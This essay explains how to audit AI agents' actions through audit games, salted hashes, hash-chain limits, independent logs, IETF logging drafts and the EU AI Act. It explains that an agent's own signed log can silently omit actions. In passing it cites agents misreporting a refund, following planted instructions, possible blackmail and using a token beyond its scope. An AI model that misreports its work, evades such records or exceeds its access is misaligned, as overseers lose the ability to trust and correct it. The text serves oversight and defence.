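If a reviewer who can't check everything always checks the largest payments, a thief who knows this will take a smaller one. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) treats the problem as a game in which an auditor announces how likely she is to inspect each target, and an attacker then picks the target that suits him best. The probabilities can be public as long as nobody knows in advance which targets the random draw will select for inspection.

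Suppose an employee can forge one of three payments, worth €4,000, €1,600 and €500, and the head of accounts has time to check one. If she catches him, he gets nothing and pays a fine of €800. When she checks a payment worth *G* with probability *p*, his expected gain from forging it is

(1 − *p*)*G* − 800*p*.

| How she divides her checks | The thief's best choice | His expected gain |
|---|---|---|
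| always the €4,000 payment | €1,600 | €1,600 |
| one time in three for each | €4,000 | €2,400 |
| two times in three for €4,000, one in three for €1,600, never for €500 | €4,000 or €1,600 | €800 |

In the last row, the €4,000 and €1,600 payments are equally attractive to him, so he gains nothing by switching between them. She never needs to check the €500 payment, because it is worth less than the €800 he can expect from either of the others. Blocki and colleagues prove that the best solution to their game may also leave some targets uninspected.

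A higher fine would reduce the thief's gain, but Blocki and colleagues also account for the harm that punishment does to the employer. A hospital that imposes heavy fines may make its staff fearful and less productive. Their method therefore sets the fine and the inspection probabilities together, and it can come as close to the best solution as the user wants in a reasonable time. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several inspectors, each of whom may have the expertise or authority to check only some targets.

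Yan and colleagues applied a similar model to the Vanderbilt alerts. Their auditor sorts alerts by type, puts the types in a random order of priority and limits the time spent on each type. Finding the exact best policy is NP-hard, meaning no known method can solve every large case quickly, so the researchers used approximations. The approximations did better than methods that ignored the attacker's response, on the hospital's logs and on a set of credit card applications.

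These models suit a forger or a dishonest employee, who will look for payments that nobody checks. A faulty agent doesn't look for them, so to catch mistakes, the firm should put its checks where it expects to lose the most money in total, even if each loss is small. If 3,000 genuine payments total €540,000, the average payment is €180. Two hundred duplicates of that size would cost the firm €36,000, even though each would be too small to attract a thief.

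### How much of each action to keep

The firm must also decide how much to keep about each action it selects. It can store the full content, only the main details, or just a hash. The table shows these options for an email that an agent sends.

| What the firm stores | What a reader can find | What a leak of the record exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Full text and attachments | a home address in the text, or a link that carries stolen data | the whole message |
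| Sender, recipient, time and attachment names | a wrong recipient or an unexpected attachment | who writes to whom, when and with which files |
| Salted hash | nothing until someone discloses the message | how many messages there were, and when |

The details of each payment are enough to find many wrong ones, and duplicates too if the details include the invoice number. A reader often needs the full text of what the agent read to find out that an attacker manipulated the agent. But a log of everything an agent reads would also be valuable to a thief like the one who searched Drift customers' support cases for passwords.

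With a hash, the firm can keep the content private and still prove later what it was. For a payment, this works as follows:

1. The recording system writes down the details of the payment and adds a salt, which is a long random number.
2. It computes the hash *d* = *H*(salt, details) and sends only *d* to an outside auditor.
3. The firm keeps the details and the salt.
4. If there is a dispute, the firm shows both to the auditor, who computes the hash again and compares it with *d*.

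If the firm has since changed €4,800 to €480, the two hashes won't match. A match therefore proves that the firm is showing the record it made at the time, but not that the record was true.

The salt prevents anyone from finding the payee and amount by guessing. The firm has 40 suppliers, and there are 500,000 possible amounts in cents up to €5,000. Without a salt, an auditor could hash all 20 million combinations on an ordinary computer and see which one matched. With a long enough salt, he would have to guess a random number as well. The salt also makes deletion simple, because once the firm erases the details and the salt, nobody can learn anything about the payment from the remaining hash except when the firm recorded it.

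But a hash on its own doesn't help anyone find misuse. The auditor sees 3,000 random-looking strings and can't tell which one is for a forged invoice. Even the two payments to Harlan Paper have different hashes, because each has its own salt. The firm could add a second hash of the payee and invoice number that uses the same secret key every time. Payments for the same bill would then share a second hash, so a program could find duplicates without seeing whom the firm had paid. This would reveal slightly more to the auditor, who would learn how often bills repeat.

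The firm may also refuse to disclose a record, or claim to have lost the salt. The auditor can then prove only that the firm recorded something at that time. A contract or law would have to set the consequences of a refusal, for example by allowing the auditor to treat the payment as unexplained.

Hashes are more useful if the auditor checks some payments without waiting for a dispute. He can pick 150 of the 3,000 at random and ask the firm to disclose them. The firm can't alter them, because it sent the hashes before it knew which payments he would choose. The other 2,850 stay private. If the owner has paid Tarn Consulting 40 times, there is about an 87% chance that the auditor will see at least one of Tarn's invoices. He will still have to ask what Tarn did for the money.

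## Who must write the action record, and what can be concluded from it?

The auditor can pick his 150 random payments only from those the firm recorded. If the firm had left out its 40 payments to Tarn Consulting, he would have received 2,960 hashes instead of 3,000, with no sign that any were missing. What he can conclude therefore depends on who wrote the records and whether they could have left any out.

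### What a hash chain can't reveal

Firms often protect a log with a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it. For three entries *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃, the software computes

*d*₁ = *H*(*e*₁), *d*₂ = *H*(*d*₁, *e*₂), *d*₃ = *H*(*d*₂, *e*₃)

and signs the last result. Suppose the entries are three payments by the invoice agent and the auditor keeps a copy of *d*₃. If the firm later changes the amount in *e*₂, then *d*₂ and *d*₃ change too, and the auditor notices. The chain protects the log's integrity, which means that nobody altered the recorded entries.

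Completeness means that the log leaves nothing out, and the chain doesn't guarantee it. If the software doesn't record the second payment, it computes *H*(*e*₁) and then *H*(*d*₁, *e*₃). This produces a valid two-entry chain, identical to the log of an agent that made only the first and third payments. Signing the entries doesn't help, because a signature proves only who signed them. Numbering them doesn't help either if the same software assigns the numbers, because it will number the third payment two. The Merkle trees in Certificate Transparency have the same limit.

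Even integrity depends on someone outside the firm holding a copy of a recent hash, called a checkpoint. Without that outside copy, the firm can change *e*₂, recompute every later hash and sign the log again.

Zhao cites *Hearsay*, an experiment by Dai and colleagues on logs that an agent's software keeps about itself. The researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The sample is small, but the hash chain result is unsurprising because checking a hash chain only compares the log with itself.

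Financial auditors test separately whether recorded events happened and whether the books include every event. To test completeness, they start from an outside source, such as a supplier's confirmation, and look for the matching entry in the books. An auditor of the invoice agent would start with the bank statement and look for each payment in the agent's log.

### One claim and three logs

Zhao illustrates such a comparison with the case of the email to a press address. Zhao constructed the case for teaching and ran no agent, so it isn't evidence of how real agents behave.

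A firm's agent reads the folder for one legal matter, summarises it and emails documents. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this claim, because it doesn't define approval or specify the period it covers. Zhao's method requires the auditor and the firm to agree on four things before anyone reads a record: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

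The rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm between 1 and 31 March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. For each such email, P-7 requires the authorization server to issue a grant that lists the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. The person may approve several documents for one recipient at once, but a grant that the agent obtained on its own behalf doesn't count.

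This claim is narrower than the original sentence because it leaves out emails without attachments. It would not cover a message like the one in which Muse gave out Matt Robb's address.

Three systems write the records. The agent keeps its own log, the authorization server keeps the grant log, and the mail gateway logs every delivery and computes its own hash of each attachment. From these the auditor reaches one of three verdicts:

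- The claim is contradicted if the records prove that at least one email broke the policy.
- It is supported if the records demonstrably cover every email and each one complied.
- Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

The table shows the five situations, or evidence states, that Zhao goes through.

| State | What the auditor has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | only the agent's configuration | March claim undecidable |
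| B | three logs that agree about one email | this email complied; the March claim needs the others too |
| C | a delivery and a click on "confirm", but no grant in a complete grant log | this email broke P-7; March claim contradicted |
| D | an email with no grant reference, and a gap in the grant log for that hour | undecidable for this email |
| E | a valid signed agent log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | undecidable for the fourth email |

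In state A, the configuration shows what the agent may do but not what it sent in March, so the auditor is in the same position as a reader who has only the entry for grant G-118.

In state B, the authorization server recorded at 10:02:11 on 4 March that a user called Alvarez approved a grant for one recipient and one attachment. The agent logged the email at 10:02:14. A second later, the gateway logged its delivery to the same recipient with the same hash. The auditor doesn't have to trust the agent's log here, because two other systems recorded the same details.

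State C is the email to the press address, which the user confirmed only in a chat window. One such email contradicts the claim about the whole month. It proves that the firm didn't follow its own policy, but not that the user didn't want to send the document.

State D covers the email whose grant record the firm may have lost in the storage migration. An auditor should not report a violation on that basis, because a missing record does not show that the email was unauthorized. Zhao would have the auditor report the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping.

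In state E, the agent's log passes every cryptographic check but has no entry for an email that the gateway delivered from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the email by a route its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The auditor can't tell which happened without another record that identifies the sender. The gateway could provide that record in future if it also recorded which program sent each email.

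The payment to Delmont Trading, which appears in the bank's records but not in the agent's log, would be just as ambiguous. From the mismatch alone, an investigator couldn't tell whether a thief used the agent's token or the agent made the payment and failed to log it, though the network address of the request might show which.

None of the five states supports the March claim. To support it, the auditor would need a complete gateway log for March and would have to match every email in it to a valid grant.

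### Three conditions for support

Zhao derives three conditions from the case and proves that, under a simple model, an auditor can never properly call a claim supported unless they are met. In the model, the audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. It may leave actions out of its log but never invents any. Independent writers, such as the mail gateway, accurately record what passes through them, and the audited party can't change their records.

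The first condition is that independent records cover every action. The proof resembles the earlier argument about the grant log. Take a history *h* in which the claim is true. Now add one forbidden action that the audited party doesn't log and no independent system sees, and call the result *h*′. Let *A* stand for the audited party's records and *I* for the independent ones. Then

*A*(*h*) = *A*(*h*′) and *I*(*h*) = *I*(*h*′),

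so the auditor must give the same verdict on both, and "supported" would be wrong for *h*′. He can rule out *h*′ only if the extra action would have left a trace in *I*.

The second is that the approval record includes the details that the policy requires a person to approve. Suppose the invoice firm's policy requires a person to approve every payee and amount. The authorization server's entry can prove that the head of accounts approved G-118, but not that she approved €4,180 for Harlan Paper. The same entry would exist even if she had never seen that bill. If only the agent's log records her approval of the bill, the claim that she approved it remains unsupported, because the agent is the party under audit.

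The third is that the auditor checks completeness separately from integrity. Signatures and outside checkpoints don't make the agent's log complete, because a payment that was never logged changes neither the signed entries nor the checkpoint.

These conditions make it much easier to contradict a claim than to support it. If the invoice firm claims that it owed every payment, the second payment to Harlan Paper and the firm's purchase records are enough to disprove the claim. To support it, an auditor would have to match each of the 3,000 payments to a debt and show that the agent couldn't have paid anyone by another route.

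A random sample can't provide that support. If 58 of the 3,000 payments were wrong, a sample of 150 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. A clean sample is good evidence that wrong payments are rare, but not that there are none. Zhao doesn't discuss sampling, although a real audit of a busy agent would probably depend on it.

Some of the model's assumptions are also optimistic, because agents do record things that never happened. Claude, for example, told a vending-machine customer that it had processed a refund when it had not. An auditor therefore has to check both that each payment in the bank statement appears in the agent's log and that each payment in the log appears in the bank statement.

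The model also assumes that an approval from a signed-in account comes from the account's owner. The ServiceNow flaw, which let attackers pose as administrators, would make this assumption false.

How independent the writer of the action record must be depends on whom the auditor suspects. In Zhao's case, other teams at the same firm run the mail gateway and the authorization server. That separation is enough to check the agent or its developers, but not the owner, who could order all three teams to hand over edited logs. To investigate the payments to Tarn Consulting, a court-appointed administrator should get the statement directly from the bank.

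For the same reason, no single system is the right one to record everything the invoice agent does. The bank is best placed to record payments and the mail gateway to record emails. The authorization server records approvals, and the purchasing system records what the firm ordered. The agent's own log is still useful for information no other system has, such as the text the agent read before it paid Norvik's forged invoice.

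Zhao didn't test the method on real audits. To test it, a researcher would plant known violations in a full set of records, delete some of the records and re-sign the shortened log. The researcher would then count how often auditors still reached the right verdict and how often they mistook missing records for a violation.

### What an entry has to contain

Independent and complete records are of little use if the entries don't contain the facts in dispute. Janssen proposes a criterion for yes-or-no questions about particular events. To answer one, a record must contain two things: the legal category of the events, and the relation between them on which the answer depends. Four examples show what an ordinary action log lacks, if it gives only the action, its time and whether the system permitted it:

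| Question | What the log lacks |
|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | what kind of data it was, and whether the channel led outside |
| Could a person have intervened? | who had the authority to stop the agent, and how much time they had |
| Did the information barrier hold? | whether the message to the traders drew on the deal-room file |
| Was the agent's authority valid when it was used? | the scope and dates of the grant, and any revocation |

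The answer to the last question can depend on a few minutes. Suppose the head of accounts revokes a grant at 14:00 and the bank makes a payment under it at 14:05. The payment record shows a successful payment with a valid token. Kasselman and colleagues allow two kinds of token, one that the bank can check by itself and one that it has to check with the authorization server. With the first kind, a bank that hasn't heard of the revocation may accept the token until it expires. An auditor can tell that the payment came after the revocation only if the records link it to the grant and show when the grant was revoked.

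The record needs both of Janssen's parts. A record may prove that a file crossed the firm's boundary without showing that it contained patient data. It may also label a file as confidential and a message as external without showing that the message came from the file.

The criterion is necessary but not sufficient. Janssen accepts that a record can meet it and still be incomplete, wrongly labelled or dishonest. The invoice firm's owner could label each payment to Tarn as "consulting fees" and link it to one of Tarn's invoices. The entry would then have a category and a relation, even though the category was false.

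The criterion may also tell readers little. It is close to true by definition that no one can answer a question from a log that lacks the relevant facts, and Janssen concedes that the criterion may be trivial if the records firms already keep contain both parts. In practice, a firm can use it as a checklist, going through each question it expects from a regulator to see whether its log has the fields needed to answer it.

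Janssen plans an experiment that could show whether the missing fields matter in practice. Three panels of experts would judge the same cases:

1. The first panel gets a plain action log.
2. The second also gets a graph of where information came from, but no legal categories.
3. The third gets both the relations and the categories.

The main measure is the share of questions each panel answers correctly. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations, the criterion would be false or trivial for such cases. If the second did as well as the third on questions that depend on categories, recording those categories would look unnecessary. Janssen's technical report of July 2026 describes this plan but gives no results, so only argument supports the criterion so far.

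### What current designs would record

Engineers at the IETF are drafting formats for agents' records. All the drafts below are works in progress, and no one has to follow them.

In September 2026 the working group published AIMS (AI Identity Management System), the successor to the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. It requires tamper-evident logs, but according to Zhao its seven minimum fields still leave out the recipient and the amount.

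The omission is odd because the amount may already be in the system. Kasselman and colleagues describe transaction tokens, which a service can use to pass a request between its components. These tokens can carry the transaction amount, so that a thief who copies one can't use it for a larger payment. A bank that used them would only need to log the amount.

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, pay more attention to who writes the record. Their draft, last revised on 7 September 2026, is an individual proposal that no working group has adopted. It has four types of record:

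- Interaction records contain what the user asked for and approved.
- Action records describe calls to outside systems.
- Delegation records show which agent passed authority to which other agent.
- Authorization transition records show each change in permissions, such as a new grant or a revocation.

A shared identifier links the records of one task. In one example, a user asks her agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. With linked records from all three agents, she could see where the instruction to book a cheap flight got lost and whom to ask for a refund.

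In this design, a service such as a bank also writes its own record, based on the request it received and not on the agent's account of it. That fits Zhao's first condition, but the sample action record wouldn't meet the second. The sample, for an agent creating a calendar event, lists the agent, the user, the calendar service, the operation and the scope of the permission. It has no field for the event's date or guests. A payment record in the same format would show that the invoice agent asked the bank for a payment, but not the payee or the amount. The sample is only an illustration, and Kühlewind and Birkholz leave the real format to later work, which could add the payee and amount.

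This design and several others rely on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), an IETF architecture for public or shared logs of signed statements. Its logs are append-only, like those of Certificate Transparency, and the writer of a record gets a receipt for each statement it registers.

As Kühlewind and Birkholz explain, the receipt proves that the statement existed when the service registered it, and nobody can later deny or change it. SCITT doesn't determine what a statement contains. If the bank registers a payment with its payee and amount, the receipt covers both, but if it registers only "payment made", the receipt covers only those words. An action that nobody registers gets no receipt and leaves no visible gap in the log.

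Where a transparency service might be compromised, Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend registering records with several and checking that the services' histories agree. They also warn that registering even a hash reveals that an interaction took place and when.

Another individual draft at the IETF comes closest to recording the details of an action. It proposes a signed record called a permit, which contains a hash of the exact bytes of a request when someone authorises it. A second record, made when the agent sends the request, contains a hash of what it sent. If the head of accounts authorised €480 to Harlan Paper and the agent sent a request for €4,800, the hashes would differ. An auditor would still need the request itself to read the payee and the amount. If the agent's own software writes the second record, the comparison is only as reliable as that software.

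| Design | Would it record the recipient or amount? |
|---|---|
| AIMS | not among the minimum fields |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | not in the sample record; final format undecided |
| SCITT | only if the writer includes them in the statement |
| Permit draft | yes, through a hash of the whole request |

The IETF's *VAP Framework* (2026), a draft that builds on SCITT, aims for audit trails that are "tamper-evident and provably complete". It rightly treats these as separate goals. But if Zhao's argument holds, no arrangement of signatures over an agent's own log can prove completeness, so any proof would have to draw on a system that the agent can't avoid or control.

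### What European law requires

Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, providers must build high-risk AI systems that can log events automatically throughout the systems' lifetime. Zhao notes that, under a July 2026 amendment, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The invoice agent only pays a firm's bills, so it is probably in neither group, and the duty may never apply to it.

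For the systems it covers, Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who has to write them. Janssen points out that it also doesn't expressly require a log to label events with legal categories or to link them. A provider could therefore meet at least part of the duty with a log that can't show whether protected data left the company. Two technical standards on logging, one international and one European, were near completion in September 2026 and may fill some of these gaps.

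Janssen considers Article 14 a stronger reason to keep better records. It requires that people be able to understand, intervene in and override a high-risk system. A company can't use its log as evidence that oversight was possible if the log doesn't show whether anyone had the authority and time to stop an agent. Janssen doesn't claim that either article prescribes a particular format, and a well-structured log alone would not satisfy Article 14.

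### What matching records leave open

All three logs agree about the email in state B, which is the best case an auditor can hope for, but they don't show what Alvarez understood when approving it. The grant identified the attachment by its hash, a string that no person can read. If someone had put the wrong document in the folder beforehand, Alvarez could have approved its hash and the gateway would have confirmed a match. Article 14 requires overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily, but Zhao notes that a log of confirmations is no evidence of that awareness. Very fast approvals would be a reason for suspicion, since a clerk who approves 40 payments in 40 seconds can't have read the bills, but spending a minute on each wouldn't prove that the clerk had read them.

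The records also don't show why the agent acted. When the invoice agent pays Harlan Paper twice, the bank statement is the same whether the agent misread a reminder or followed a planted instruction. The firm needs to know which happened so that it can either repair the agent or search for the attacker. A copy of the emails the agent read would help. Kühlewind and Birkholz would also let interaction records include the model's written reasoning where the model's developer exposes it, but that reasoning may not reflect what drove the choice. They list model alignment among the problems their architecture doesn't solve.

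Some rules depend on the meaning of what an agent writes. Suppose a policy bars the document agent from disclosing identifying information, and the agent writes that a client is "the only dentist on the island". The message contains no name, address or number that a program could search for, but every islander would know who the client is. Someone has to read the text and judge it, and two careful readers may disagree. Cases are harder when they depend on how the recipient will understand a message. Alex's email to Kyle Johnson could be blackmail even if no sentence in it is false or confidential to him.

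An independent record covers only the actions that pass through the system keeping it. The bank's statement can be complete and still omit what the agent paid from an account at another bank. The PocketOS agent used a token that its owner had made for a different tool, so the request might never have passed through a gateway for approved tools. Janssen's examples include a person who reads a confidential figure on one screen and types it into another, and a summary that no longer shows which document it came from. Kühlewind and Birkholz add a service that refuses to record what it did, and collusion between everyone who keeps a record. A firm can close the other routes it knows about, for example by blocking all internet access except through the gateway, but it can't prove from the logs that it found them all.
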